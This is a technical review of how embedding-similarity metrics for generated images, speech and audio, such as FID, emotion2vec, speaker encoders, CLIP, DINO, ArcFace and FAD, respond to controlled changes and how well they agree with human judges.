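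Nearly every change moves the score a little, so researchers have to compare how much each change moves it. Suppose a grader checks that a generated picture shows the right dog. Swapping the dog for another of its breed lowers the similarity by 0.05, and swapping the lawn behind it for a beach lowers it by 0.12. The grader responds to the dog, but it still scores the wrong dog on the original lawn higher than the right dog on a beach. The most revealing tests therefore change the judged property in one image and a nuisance factor in another, and record which change lowers the score more.

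A controlled test shows what the score responds to, but not how often the grader errs in use, because the researcher decides how often each difficulty comes up. If a grader always picks the wrong dog on the lawn over the right dog elsewhere, but only 1 in 50 real comparisons offers that choice, this failure causes errors in 2% of comparisons. The share could be far higher for a customer who owns two similar dogs and photographs both in the same garden.

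### Emotion scores that follow the words

Developers often check whether generated speech has the right emotion by measuring the similarity between emotion2vec vectors. Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this similarity score in *The False Resonance*, mostly on existing recordings with emotion labels.

Each test used a triplet of recordings: a reference, one with the same emotion label, and one with a different label. The score was correct if it placed the reference closer to the recording with the same label, so random guessing would be correct half the time. Tsai and colleagues built the triplets in four ways.

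| Condition | Recording with the right emotion | Recording with the wrong emotion |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Any speaker, any words | Any speaker, any words |
| Matched | Reference's speaker and words | Reference's speaker and words |
| Speaker distractor | Different speaker, reference's words | Reference's speaker and words |
| Linguistic distractor | Reference's speaker, different words | Reference's speaker and words |

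The recordings came from six collections in English, Chinese and Russian and were labeled neutral, happy, sad or angry. For most conditions, the researchers drew 1,000 triplets from a collection and repeated the draw five times. Two English collections, CREMA-D and MSP-Improv, had enough parallel recordings for all four conditions. The emotions in MSP-Improv are more spontaneous than the acted ones in CREMA-D.

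Before running the triplet tests, Tsai and colleagues compared 1,000 random pairs from each collection. The similarities consistently fell between 0.92 and 0.98, so a score of 0.95 is almost useless for judging whether two recordings share an emotion. They then subtracted the average vector from every recording's embedding to spread the scores out. Results without that correction were no better.

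The table gives the share of triplets that the score got right. Emotion2vec+ is a family of three fine-tuned versions of emotion2vec. The researchers did not test these three on CREMA-D because it was part of the models' training data.

| Condition | emotion2vec on CREMA-D | emotion2vec on MSP-Improv | emotion2vec+ on MSP-Improv |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 55.7% | 55.3% | 58.1–63.0% |
| Matched | 63.1% | 49.8% | 60.0–69.3% |
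| Speaker distractor | 43.9% | 37.9% | 51.9–57.8% |
| Linguistic distractor | 3.38% | 20.1% | 50.1–53.5% |

An encoder that captured nothing relevant would score about 50%. The 3.38% score is far lower because the vectors carry a strong signal that is mostly about the words. The effects can be estimated roughly from the CREMA-D column if random variation follows the same bell curve in every condition. Compared with sharing the reference's emotion, sharing its words raises the similarity about 6.5 times as much, and sharing its speaker about 1.5 times as much.

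The emotion2vec+ versions resist the distractors better, but they do little better than guessing against the linguistic distractor. The smaller "seed" version beat "large" in all four conditions. Encoders designed for emotion weren't always better than general ones. TERA, a general speech network, beat emotion2vec in every condition on CREMA-D and got 58.8% right against the linguistic distractor. On MSP-Improv, however, TERA got only 29.9% right when the wrong recording shared the reference's speaker.

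The result in the matched condition is in some ways more worrying, because no other property competes with emotion there, yet emotion2vec still did no better than guessing on MSP-Improv. The coarse labels may explain part of the shortfall. Tsai and colleagues didn't ask listeners to judge the same triplets, so we don't know how close to 100% a good listener would come.

The scores were no better at measuring degrees of emotion. Some of the collections include ratings of each recording from 1 to 5 for valence (how pleasant the emotion is) and arousal (how energetic it is). Similarity should fall as the gap between two recordings' ratings grows, giving a strongly negative correlation, but the correlations were between 0 and −0.20 for every encoder and collection. In triplets where one recording had the same rating as the reference and the other differed by at least one point, the matching recording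 received the higher similarity score 51% to 62% of the time.

Despite these results, emotion2vec has a good record in recognising emotions. Tsai and colleagues suggest that this is because a classifier trained on its vectors learns to ignore the entries that carry words and voice, while cosine similarity uses every entry. Suppose the first entry is 1 for angry speech and −1 for happy speech, and the second is 5 for one sentence and −5 for another. The reference is angry speech, (1, 5). Angry speech with the other sentence is (1, −5), and happy speech with the same sentence is (−1, 5). A classifier that uses only the first entry always identifies the emotion correctly. The cosine similarity to the reference is −0.92 for the angry recording and 0.92 for the happy one.

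The linguistic distractor rarely arises when researchers compare two speech generators, because both usually speak the same new sentence, so the 3.38% is a poor guide to errors in benchmarks. Tsai and colleagues also ran a test much closer to ordinary use. Five researchers heard a reference clip and two generated clips, both in a clone of the reference speaker's voice and with the same words as each other. They chose the one whose emotion was closer to the reference, or said it was hard to tell. The study kept 400 triplets on which at least four of the five agreed.

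The three emotion2vec+ versions agreed with the listeners on 52.25% to 65% of these triplets. Guessing on 400 triplets would usually produce 45% to 55% agreement, so the weakest version may have been no better than guessing, while the strongest was clearly better. The study had already removed the triplets that divided the listeners, which should have made the task easier. A score that disagrees with listeners on a third or more of the clear cases is a weak basis for choosing between two similar systems.

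Taking the vector from a different layer of emotion2vec didn't solve the problem. The distractors disrupted the score at every layer, and agreement with the listeners fell from 58% at the first layer to 45% at the last, which is the one developers usually use.

### When speaker encoders disagree

Another kind of test keeps the recordings fixed and changes only the encoder. *No-Shot Text-to-Speech* (Francis, Netzorg and colleagues, 2026) did this as part of a study of how well speech generators clone the voices of queer and transgender people. The study used 14 speakers with "gender-expansive" voices, meaning that the speakers identify as something other than cisgender, and 14 comparison speakers from a general collection. Six generators cloned each voice from about ten seconds of speech and read 15 sentences with it. Three speaker encoders then compared every clone with its reference, and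 16 listeners rated the likeness of clones of eight of the speakers from 0 to 100.

In the table, "better" means the likeness was significantly higher for the gender-expansive voices than for the comparison voices, and "worse" means it was significantly lower.

| Generator | Listeners | ECAPA-TDNN | TitaNet-L | ReDimNet-M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | Better | Better | No clear difference | Better |
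| E2 TTS | Better | Better | Better | Better |
| CosyVoice2 | Better | Better | No clear difference | Better |
| ZONOS | No clear difference | Better | Worse | No clear difference |
| XTTS | Worse | No clear difference | No clear difference | Better |
| LinaSpeech | Worse | Worse | Worse | Worse |

The encoders give opposite results for one generator, ZONOS. A developer checking it for bias would conclude that it favours gender-expansive voices if they used ECAPA-TDNN, and the opposite if they used TitaNet-L. Both encoders would have scored the same recordings, so the disagreement must come from the encoders.

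The result for XTTS is more serious, because SIM scores from all three encoders failed to reflect a difference that listeners heard. Listeners rated its clones of gender-expansive voices 43 on average, against 55 for the comparison voices. The scores from two encoders showed no clear difference, and those from ReDimNet-M showed a slight advantage for the gender-expansive voices.

ReDimNet-M's results matched the listeners' judgments for five of the six generators, and ECAPA-TDNN's matched for four. All three encoders detected the largest gap, which was in LinaSpeech.

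The comparison between the two groups of speakers is less reliable than the one between encoders. The groups come from different collections, so recording quality and speaking style may differ along with gender identity. The listeners heard only four speakers from each group. The significance tests on the encoder scores also appear to treat every sentence as independent, although 15 sentences from the same speaker are not. The smaller differences, including those for ZONOS, could therefore change with a new set of speakers. Francis and colleagues suspect that the disagreements arose because the encoders' training data included too few queer and transgender voices, but they didn't test this.

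### Objects in the background of a face

Image researchers have run controlled tests for longer, mostly on FID. FID uses an Inception encoder trained on ImageNet classes, which don't include "face" or "person". In *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) investigated what such an encoder responds to in a portrait.

FID can only be computed for a collection of images, so the researchers computed it for 50,000 real faces and 49,999 generated ones, then added one more generated face. They traced how small changes in the network's feature maps would alter FID, and used this to mark the areas of the added picture that affected it most. These areas were mostly outside the face and usually coincided with the object Inception had identified, such as a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard. In pictures of cats, which ImageNet does cover,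 the marked areas fell on the animal much more often.

In a further experiment, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues changed only which generated images were selected. They classified the images with Inception, then picked a subset in which each class appeared as often as it did among the real photographs. For example, if Inception classified 3% of the real portraits as "bow tie", 3% of the selected images also had that label. FID fell by 8% to 11% on five collections, although no image had improved. The researchers then measured the same selections with other encoders.

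| Encoder | Training | Fall in Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet classes | 8.4–11.3% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet classes | 3.2–10.5% |
| SwAV | ImageNet photographs without labels | 0.4–3.2% |
| CLIP | Photographs with captions | 0.3–2.1% |

Inception's distance unsurprisingly fell most, since Inception had supplied the classes used to select the images. The fall with ResNet-50 is better evidence, because that network played no part in the selection and shares only its training task with Inception. The small changes with SwAV and CLIP suggest that encoders trained on other tasks are much less vulnerable to this manipulation.

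A fall of 10% is small, but matching only the most likely class is a crude method. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also generated 250,000 candidate images and used an optimiser to set how often each was drawn to minimise FID. They report that this lowered FID greatly, again without improving any image. They also found the same distortion occurring by accident. FastGAN, a generator trained with the help of an ImageNet network, matched the FID of StyleGAN2, but people judged FastGAN's images to be worse.

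Kabra and Balakrishnan (2024), in *F?D*, tested faces more directly by editing them. They started with 1,427 generated faces that had light skin and short hair, and no hats, glasses, make-up or frowns. For each face, they made copies that differed in roughly one attribute, such as a hat, darker skin, longer hair or wrinkles. They built pairs of collections that differed only in how common one attribute was, and measured the Fréchet distance between them with six encoders. Separately, they blurred one region of the face at a time in real photographs.

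The distance computed with Inception changed most in response to hats. It barely changed in response to wrinkles, a fuller face, a frown or the blurring of everyone's eyes. A face generator that always drew eyes badly could therefore still have a good FID.

Two of the six encoders were versions of SwAV with the same architecture and training method but different training photographs. The version trained on ImageNet responded strongly to hats, and the version trained on faces responded strongly to skin tone. The face version did not detect blurred eyes, noses and mouths, however, and neither did a network trained to classify race, age and gender. An ArcFace network did detect them, presumably because it was trained to recognise individuals, which depends on those features.

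CLIP responded to every attribute and every blurred region, and Kabra and Balakrishnan recommend it over encoders trained on ImageNet. Their evidence supports using it to compare collections, but is weaker for scoring single images. Suppose a change shifts one feature by 0.2 standard deviations. Between two collections of 1,000 images each, the shift in the average is more than four times its standard error and easy to detect. But given one changed and one unchanged image, a grader using that feature would pick the changed one only about 56% of the time.

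Greater sensitivity isn't always an advantage. For example, a grader that checks whether a portrait shows the right woman should ignore her hat. Changing one attribute of a face with an image generator can also change others that tend to occur with it, which limits the edited faces as a test.

### Distortions that improve FID

The tests on faces changed what the pictures showed. Jayasumana and colleagues instead damaged the pictures and checked whether FID got worse. They used VQGAN, a network that converts an image into a grid of codes and can rebuild the image from them. They replaced some of the codes at random before rebuilding, which warped shapes and smeared details.

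When each code had a 20% chance of being replaced, a set of generated images was visibly damaged, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02. The researchers' own measure, CMMD, rose from 0.721 to 1.190, correctly showing a loss of quality. FID also misranked distorted images from a second generator, Stable Diffusion.

The result depends on the type of damage. Earlier tests had shown that FID detects simple noise and blur. Jayasumana and colleagues suggest that this is because Inception's training photographs contained few such distortions, so noisy and blurred images produce unusual features. Rebuilding an image from scrambled codes, by contrast, changes shapes but leaves much of the picture looking clean.

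FID showed the same weakness on pictures that had not been deliberately damaged. The generator Muse visibly improves each picture over several steps. Over the eight steps that Jayasumana and colleagues examined, CMMD fell steadily, while FID rose as if the pictures were getting worse. In the last five of Stable Diffusion's 100 steps, where the changes are subtle, CMMD again fell steadily, but FID rose in the final two.

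To check that the later pictures were better, the researchers had each pair of images judged by three people. One image came from the full version of Muse and the other from a version that stopped early. Both versions used the same 1,633 prompts and random starting points.

| Measure | Full version | Stopped early | Better version according to the measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs won with raters | 92.5% | 6.9% | Full |
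| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 | Stopped early |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 | Stopped early |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 | Full |

The vote was so lopsided that FID almost certainly ranked the two versions wrongly. But this was a single comparison between two versions of one generator, which the researchers made differ in a way they knew FID handled badly. It doesn't show how often FID misranks generators that compete in practice.

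CMMD differs from FID in both encoder and distance formula, so its success doesn't show which change helped. KID combines Inception vectors with a kernel distance and produced the same error as FID, which suggests that Inception is the main cause. However, KID's cubic kernel is less sensitive than CMMD's Gaussian one, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

### Separating the encoder from the distance

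Gallegati and colleagues compare distances more cleanly, because their tests of APEX pair the same encoders with different distances. They took 1,000 images from each of six collections, including photographs of everyday scenes, faces, chest X-rays, satellite pictures and generated art. They damaged these images in six ways, at five strengths. The damage included blur, noise, JPEG compression, colour shifts and distortions inside a generator's compressed version of the image.

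Even two undamaged samples from the same collection differ slightly, so the researchers first measured the distance between the samples in each of 20 undamaged pairs. They counted a form of damage as detected if the average distance it produced exceeded 95% of those distances. The table gives the share of the 180 combinations of collection, damage and strength that each method detected.

| Encoder | Distance | Damage detected |
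|---|---|---|
| Inception | Fréchet (FID) | 87.2% |
| Inception | Kernel (KID) | 89.4% |
| DINOv2 | Kernel | 93.3% |
| DINOv2 | Sliced Wasserstein (APEX) | 93.3% |
| CLIP | Kernel (CMMD) | 96.7% |
| CLIP | Sliced Wasserstein (APEX) | 96.7% |

Changing the distance while keeping the encoder made almost no difference, but replacing Inception with CLIP raised detection by at least seven percentage points. So most of the improvement in detecting damage comes from the newer encoders, and APEX's distance has no advantage over an ordinary kernel for this purpose.

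LPIPS detected only 66.7%, but the test is poorly suited to it. LPIPS measures the distance between an image and its original, and here that distance had to exceed a baseline computed from pairs of unrelated images, which are already far apart.

The sliced Wasserstein distance did make scores more consistent across subjects. The same damage can produce a larger score on faces than on X-rays. CMMD's scores for the same damage typically differed between two collections by a factor of about 2.1. The factor was about 1.8 for APEX with the same CLIP encoder and about 1.9 for FID. Even at 1.8, scores vary too much for a developer to set an alarm level on faces and use it on X-rays.

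These results apply to collections, but scores for single images can also be unreliable as damage increases. *SymKL* (2026) tested measures that compare a damaged image with its original, including LPIPS and a distance based on CLIP, on KADID-10k, a dataset of photographs with distortions at several strengths. The paper, which proposes its own measure, reports that scores from several widely used measures did not worsen steadily as the distortion grew.

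### Faults that a better encoder leaves in place

Some faults lie in the distance formula, so replacing the encoder doesn't remove them. FID compares sets of images by the mean and covariance of their Inception vectors. In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with 512 images of random noise and adjusted the pixels until these statistics nearly matched those of real ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise to a person, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by 512 held-out real photographs.

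The real photographs scored so badly partly because 512 images are too few for a reliable FID. But Chen found the same reversal with larger samples of feature vectors. With 2,500 vectors on each side, two sets of real photographs had an FID of 19.5, while a set of artificial vectors in two clusters, adjusted to have the right mean and covariance, scored 0.003. Similar constructions also produced misleadingly low Fréchet distances with DINO vectors.

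No ordinary generator would produce noise that happened to match 2,048 means and millions of covariances. The experiment matters more when developers train or select a generator for a low FID, because an optimiser can find solutions that would not arise by chance.

Loss of variety is a more common problem. Chen imitated it by pulling feature vectors towards their average, so that a factor of 0.9 leaves each vector at 90% of its original distance from the average. Any loss of variety should raise FID, which measures distance from the real collection. With 2,500 real images on each side, however, FID fell from 19.50 with no shrinking to 19.43 at a factor of 0.9, a slightly better score for the less varied set.

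The formula explains how this can happen. Let T be the total variance in each collection, and let B be the trace of (ΣΣ′)^½, the term that measures how well the two covariance matrices line up. If the generator's vectors shrink by a factor c, the part of FID that depends on the covariances is

T + c²T − 2cB.

With unlimited samples from the same distribution, B equals T, and the result is correctly lowest at c = 1. With limited samples, the two matrices never match exactly, so B is smaller than T. If B is 0.9T, the result is 0.20T at c = 1 and 0.19T at c = 0.9. A generator with slightly too little variety then scores better than one with the right amount.

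The effect shrinks as the number of images grows, but it can be large in small tests. Chen compared a mild loss of variety with a severe one 100 times, using 200 images on each side and vectors reduced to 128 numbers. FID gave the severe loss the worse score in only 27 cases and KID in 64, compared with about 50 expected by chance.

Neither score shows the direction of an error. In the test with 2,500 images, FID was nearly the same whether Chen shrank the vectors to 0.8 times their original spread or stretched them to 1.1 times. Many image generators have a setting called guidance that makes pictures follow the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. A developer who adjusts it and sees FID rise can't tell from the number whether the pictures have become too alike or too varied. Chen's measure, ZID, adds a signed result that distinguishes the two.

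In other parts of the same study, FID ranked shifts in the average almost perfectly and was the best of the measures at detecting missing content. When Chen removed two of the ten classes from a sample of CIFAR-10 photographs, FID detected the loss 93% of the time and ZID 85%.

Errors can also enter before the encoder receives the image. Inception takes images 299 pixels wide and high, so software must first shrink larger ones. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu tested this step in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* (2021) by resizing the same photographs with different image-processing libraries.

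Shrinking a picture properly means first averaging neighbouring pixels over an area that grows with the amount of shrinking. If one-pixel-wide stripes alternate between brightness 0 and 200, averaging each pair of pixels gives an even grey of 100, while just keeping every second pixel gives solid black or a uniform 200, depending on where the software starts. The standard FID programs for the machine-learning libraries TensorFlow and PyTorch averaged over a fixed area however much they shrank the picture. This made hair and glasses in large portraits look jagged and noisy, and the two programs produced different Inception features for the same face.

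File compression caused a similar problem. JPEG compression discards some detail, and although people rarely notice the loss, it alters the features. If the real photographs were saved as JPEGs, saving the generated images as JPEGs too could improve FID considerably, because both collections then contained the same faint artefacts. A developer could therefore improve a benchmark score by changing how the program saves its files.

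CLIP and DINOv2 also need images of a fixed size, so a grader that uses them can run into the same problem. Parmar and colleagues point out that careless shrinking lets an attacker hide one picture inside another, so that the encoder receives a shrunken copy that looks different from the full-size image. For fair comparisons, they recommend shrinking every image with the same properly averaging filter and treating compression the same way in both collections. They also released a version of FID that resizes images correctly.

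## Agreement with human judges

Controlled tests can't show whether a similarity score matches people's opinions of which outputs are good likenesses, so researchers also ask people to judge the same outputs.

### Ways of measuring agreement

Wang, Nitzan and colleagues (2026), in *The Many Senses of Visual Similarity*, note that people find it hard to give pairs of images consistent similarity scores, so researchers usually ask for comparisons instead. In a two-way choice, a rater picks which of two outputs is closer to a reference. In an odd-one-out task, the rater picks the most different of three images. The simplest measure of agreement is how often the choice implied by embedding similarity matches the rater's.

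When raters give marks on a scale, researchers usually report a correlation. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the outputs fall in the same order by score as by the raters' marks, 0 if the two orders are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. When raters accept or reject each output, a common measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen accepted output scores higher than a randomly chosen rejected one, which is 50% if the scores are random.

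A score can work well in a benchmark that ranks generators and still be nearly useless for passing or failing individual outputs. Suppose a score equals a picture's true quality plus a random error, and the standard deviation of the errors is three times that of the quality. Given two pictures from the same generator, the better one gets the higher score only about 60% of the time. Suppose also that generator A's pictures are better on average than generator B's by half a standard deviation of quality. With 1,000 pictures from each, the errors almost cancel, and A gets the higher average score more than 99.9% of the time.

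A pass-or-fail grader makes many errors even with a fairly high AUC. If the scores of outputs that human judges accepted and rejected follow bell curves of equal spread, an AUC of 80% means that a threshold set to equalize the two error rates misclassifies 28% of each group.

### One number for many kinds of similarity

Researchers fitted two widely used image measures, LPIPS and DreamSim, directly to human choices. Zhang and colleagues fitted LPIPS to choices between distorted versions of a small image patch. DreamSim, from 2023, was trained on choices between synthetic images that differed by more than blur or noise.

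Both measures give one number for each pair of pictures, whatever the person comparing them cares about. Wang and colleagues give the example of a picture of a cow statue. Some candidates match its colour, others its pose or its background, so the closest one depends on which of these matters to that person.

To test this, the researchers generated about 24,000 sets of three images that differed in several ways at once. Five raters picked the odd one out by overall similarity and by each of several aspects, such as lighting or an object's pose. The researchers dropped an aspect if three or more raters couldn't tell which image was the odd one out. The full dataset has more than a million votes, and the results below come from 2,000 sets held out for testing.

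Wang and colleagues also tested vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. They gave each model two images and an aspect, and asked it to rate the images' similarity in that aspect from 0 to 10.

| Judge | Agreement with a random rater |
|---|---|
| Guessing | 33.3% |
| LPIPS | 46.2% |
| DreamSim | 50.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best general vision-language model | 58.4% |
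| TPIPS, the researchers' own model | 64.7% |
| "Human consensus" | 67.5% |

LPIPS and DreamSim were bound to do badly, because they give the same answer for every aspect of similarity, and the researchers built the image sets so that the right answer would change with the aspect. These results show that a grader needs to account for which kind of similarity matters, but not that the two measures are bad at judging overall similarity.

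The human figure of 0.675 overstates how often raters agree with each other. It is the chance that two votes drawn from the same question match, but the formula allows both draws to pick the same vote. With five raters, this happens a fifth of the time and always counts as agreement. Removing those cases gives (0.675 − 0.2)/0.8, so two different raters agreed about 59% of the time. Gemini therefore agreed with a rater about as often as another rater did. TPIPS agreed more often, which is possible because a model that always predicts the majority's answer will agree with a typical rater more often than a second rater would.

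TPIPS had an advantage because its training votes were collected in the same way as the test votes. Wang and colleagues therefore ran a second test with outputs from 17 programs that edit images, combine them, or produce new views and 3D models from them. TPIPS scored 10.0 percentage points below the human consensus figure, and the best competitor scored 15.8 points below it.

One version of TPIPS processes both images together. Another encodes each image separately, along with the name of the aspect, and takes the cosine similarity of the two vectors. The second version is a similarity grader that accepts instructions, and it was only slightly less accurate than the first. However, a developer has to encode the whole reference library again for each aspect. The instructions also don't fully isolate an aspect. When Wang and colleagues asked about the number of objects, a picture of two ducks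 scored closer to other pictures of two ducks than to pictures of two of anything else.

### The right dog, person or object

*RefVNLI* (2025) tests graders more narrowly, on whether a generated picture shows the particular subject in a reference photograph. Most of its human labels come from DreamBench++, a set of 8,190 pictures from seven generators. Two raters marked each picture from 0 to 4, and a picture counted as correct if both gave at least 3 and one gave 4.

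The paper also introduces a grader called RefVNLI, a vision-language model fine-tuned on 1.2 million examples. Many of these are pairs of video frames, which count as a match only if they show the same subject, such as the same dog, even if it has turned around. Other examples use pictures in which software has repainted only part of the subject, such as the pattern on a bag. This trains the model to disregard changes in pose and setting but detect changes in the details that identify the subject.

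The table gives the AUC for each kind of subject. VIEScore and the DreamBench++ grader both prompt GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024. Crop-IR uses the cosine similarity between image vectors, as CLIP and DINO do here.

| Grader | Animals | People | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72.4% | 87.7% | 76.4% |
| DINO | 80.1% | 78.0% | 77.3% |
| Crop-IR | 76.9% | 85.6% | 83.4% |
| VIEScore | 63.4% | 81.1% | 76.4% |
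| DreamBench++ grader | 74.5% | 84.1% | 79.4% |
| RefVNLI | 79.4% | 86.0% | 85.7% |

RefVNLI was clearly better than CLIP and DINO on objects, but no better than DINO on animals or than CLIP on people. The prompted GPT-4o graders were worse than DINO on animals. Crop-IR's result on objects was statistically indistinguishable from RefVNLI's, so a suitable encoder can achieve most of RefVNLI's advantage over CLIP and DINO without using a vision-language model as the grader.

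None of these results is good enough for unsupervised pass-or-fail decisions. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, balanced thresholds would misjudge about 30% of object cases with DINO and about 23% with RefVNLI. Raising RefVNLI's threshold until only 5% of the wrong objects pass would also reject more than half of the right ones.

Pictures with two required subjects were even harder to grade. On a second benchmark, ImagenHub, the researchers graded each subject separately and kept the lower score. DINO's AUC was 50.0%, the same as guessing, and CLIP's was 52.6%. A single vector for the whole picture mixes both subjects, which may partly explain these low scores, but the GPT-4o graders did little better at 50.2% and 54.3%. RefVNLI reached 62.7%. The test had only 102 examples, and the researchers who built RefVNLI also relabelled many of ImagenHub's pictures, so an independent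 test would be more convincing.

RefVNLI also did worse on subjects missing from its training data. On 256 pictures of landmarks, its AUC was 82.2%, compared with 85.4% for DINO and roughly 90% for Crop-IR and the DreamBench++ grader. *RefVNLI* suggests that training the model to notice small changes made it too strict about the intricate details of buildings.

Together, these tests favour a vision-language grader when the developer needs to specify an aspect in words or can fine-tune the model on the same kind of subject. Prompting a general model does not reliably improve on DINO. GPT-4o is old, and newer models may do better at this task, but Gemini's result in Wang and colleagues' test doesn't show whether they do, because raters there compared aspects rather than individual identity.

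### Ranking image generators

Most comparisons of FID with human judgment concern whole generators. In 2023, Stein and colleagues compared FID with people's judgments of realism and recommended replacing its Inception features with DINOv2 features. More recent work has also tried to account for the prompt.

FID doesn't consider which prompt produced which picture. Koo, Hernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Text-to-Image Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance*, give the example of a generator that draws a perfect cat when asked for a dog and a perfect dog when asked for a cat. The collection as a whole contains the right animals, so its FID is close to zero. Their measure, cFreD, instead computes a Fréchet distance for each prompt x and averages the results:

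cFreD = Eₓ[ ‖μₓ − μ′ₓ‖² + Tr(Σₓ + Σ′ₓ − 2(ΣₓΣ′ₓ)^½) ].

Suppose the only feature is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and equal numbers of prompts ask for each. If a model draws dogs for the cat prompts and cats for the dog prompts, the overall mean stays at 0 and the variance at 1, so the ordinary Fréchet distance is 0. But for each prompt the means differ by 2, so cFreD is 4. A prompt often has only one reference picture, which is too few to estimate a covariance, so cFreD uses the relationship between prompt vectors and image vectors across the whole collection.

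Koo and colleagues compared several measures with people's preferences. HPDv2 covers nine generators and a set of real photographs, and Parti-Prompts covers four generators. ImageReward and HPS v2 are models trained to predict human preferences.

| Measure | Squared correlation on HPDv2 | HPDv2 pairs in the human order | Squared correlation on Parti-Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FID | 0.70 | 86.7% | 0.70 |
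| Fréchet distance with DINOv2 | 0.65 | 86.7% | 0.70 |
| CLIPScore | 0.63 | 15.6% | 0.12 |
| CMMD | 0.88 | 80.0% | 0.54 |
| cFreD | 0.97 | 91.1% | 0.73 |
| ImageReward | 0.71 | 84.4% | 0.81 |
| HPS v2 | 0.90 | 88.9% | 0.83 |

CLIPScore's squared correlation of 0.63 looks almost as good as FID's 0.70, but squaring removes the sign, and CLIPScore ranked the generators in nearly the reverse of the order people preferred. On HPDv2, the Fréchet distance ranked all ten sources in the same order whether it used Inception or DINOv2.

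The Parti-Prompts result is weaker evidence than it looks. Those prompts have no matching real photographs, so Koo and colleagues used the generated picture that people liked best as the reference for each prompt. The generator with the most votes therefore tended to supply the most references, and any metric based on distance from the references would favour it. FID, CMMD and cFreD all ranked the generators correctly, but there were only four, so this is little evidence that the metrics agree with human judges.

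In a third test, the researchers used nine newer generators and took the human ranking from a public voting site. The references were ordinary photographs from the COCO collection. The two generators that voters liked best ranked fourth and seventh with cFreD, fifth and ninth with FID, and eighth and seventh with CMMD. One possible reason is that voters prefer polished images to ordinary photographs, in which case resembling the photographs more closely would not win a generator more votes. The 0.97 is therefore a good result for a set-level score, but it comes from one set of older generators.

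### Perceived likeness in faces

ArcFace similarity, the usual automatic score for faces, had an AUC of 61.0% on DreamBench++'s pictures of people, far below CLIP's 87.7%. This doesn't show that CLIP is better at recognising people in photographs, because DreamBench++ includes cartoonish and pixelated images, while ArcFace was trained on aligned photographs of faces. Raters may also have counted hair and clothing as part of the likeness, and ArcFace's crop excludes most of the clothing.

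Guo, Schütt and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived face similarity reflects inverse-generative and naturalistic discriminative objectives*, studied perceived similarity in more detail. They trained six networks with the same older design, VGG-16, on different tasks. They didn't test ArcFace, but one network learned the same task as ArcFace, identifying people in real photographs. Another learned to classify objects, and a third learned to recover the shape, texture, pose and lighting from a computer-rendered face.

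The 864 participants saw six pairs of faces at a time and arranged them from "same person" to most different. Each of the six networks ranked the same pairs by the distance between the two faces' feature vectors. Some pairs were random, and the researchers designed others to make the networks disagree.

The six networks agreed with people about equally well on random pairs of computer-rendered faces seen from the front, but they differed clearly on the specially designed pairs. The two faces in a random pair tend to differ in everything at once, so networks that respond to different properties can still produce similar rankings. A developer who compares face encoders on random pairs could therefore miss a large difference in how they handle difficult pairs.

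The network trained to identify real people did best on realistic generated faces, but significantly worse than several other networks on rendered faces turned to different angles. Across all the tests, it was statistically tied with the object classifier and the network trained to recover shape and lighting. No network reached the noise ceiling, which is the best result possible given how much the participants disagreed. Training a network to identify people therefore doesn't guarantee that its distances will match perceived similarity, even though the two tasks seem closely related. It is uncertain how far this applies to ArcFace, which has a different design and training loss.

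The participants in Guo and colleagues' study compared people they didn't know. Ren and colleagues argue that such raters miss part of what matters when a picture is supposed to show a real person. They can compare the picture with a reference photograph, but they don't know which subtle features make the person recognisable. Friends and relatives have seen the face from many angles and with many expressions, and may reject a picture that a stranger would accept.

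Ren and colleagues therefore had several systems generate pictures of ten people. Only the person shown, or people who knew them, voted on the pictures, without being told which system had made each one. The researchers work for Phota Labs, which sells a service for preserving a person's likeness in generated images, and the study compared that service with its competitors. In about 1,000 comparisons, two versions of Phota's service ranked highest.

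Phota also scored higher on ArcFace similarity. When the researchers added Phota's service to the image generator GPT-Image-2, the average similarity of newly generated pictures rose from 0.64 to 0.78. The two rankings agree, but this is weak evidence that ArcFace measures perceived likeness. The voters considered picture quality and how well the picture followed the instructions as well as likeness, so a win could reflect any of the three. The company also chose the subjects and tasks for a test of its own product. In a better test, people who know the subject would judge likeness alone, and the researchers would report how often ArcFace agreed with them on single pictures.

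### Listening tests

Kilgour and colleagues ran an early large listening test when they introduced FAD in 2018. They took 300 five-second clips of music and damaged each in 21 ways, for example by adding noise, removing low frequencies or speeding it up. Including the original, each clip had 22 versions, which made 231 pairs per clip and 69,300 pairs in all. Twenty raters chose which version in each pair sounded more like a studio recording, and a statistical model turned their choices into a quality value for each kind of damage.

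| Measure | Correlation with listeners |
|---|---|
| FAD | 0.52 |
| Signal-to-distortion ratio | 0.39 |
| Difference between magnitude spectra | −0.01 |
| Cosine distance between waveforms | −0.15 |

Kilgour and colleagues computed cosine similarity on raw waveforms, without an encoder, so the correlation of −0.15 is not evidence against cosine similarity between feature vectors. FAD's lead over the signal-to-distortion ratio is uncertain, because the correlations cover only 21 settings. With so few points, a correlation of 0.52 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.8.

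Some of the disagreements were large. Music that the researchers had sped up considerably, which also raised its pitch, had a FAD of 0.82. Music with the frequencies below 500 hertz filtered out had a much worse FAD of 2.34, but listeners thought it sounded much more like a studio recording than the sped-up music did. VGGish, the encoder used to compute these scores, was trained to label the sounds in a clip, and sped-up music is still easy to recognise as music.

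A later study, *Correlation of Fréchet Audio Distance With Human Perception of Environmental Audio* (Tailleur, Lee and colleagues, 2024), changed only the encoder. It used sounds from nine generators in seven categories, including dog barks, rain and gunshots. Raters judged 20 sounds from each generator in each category for quality and fit to the category. The rank correlation between these ratings and FAD was below 0.1 with VGGish but above 0.5 with PANNs-WGM-LogMel, a network trained on sounds that people had labelled by listening. VGGish's training labels describe whole videos, so a label can name something that is visible but silent.

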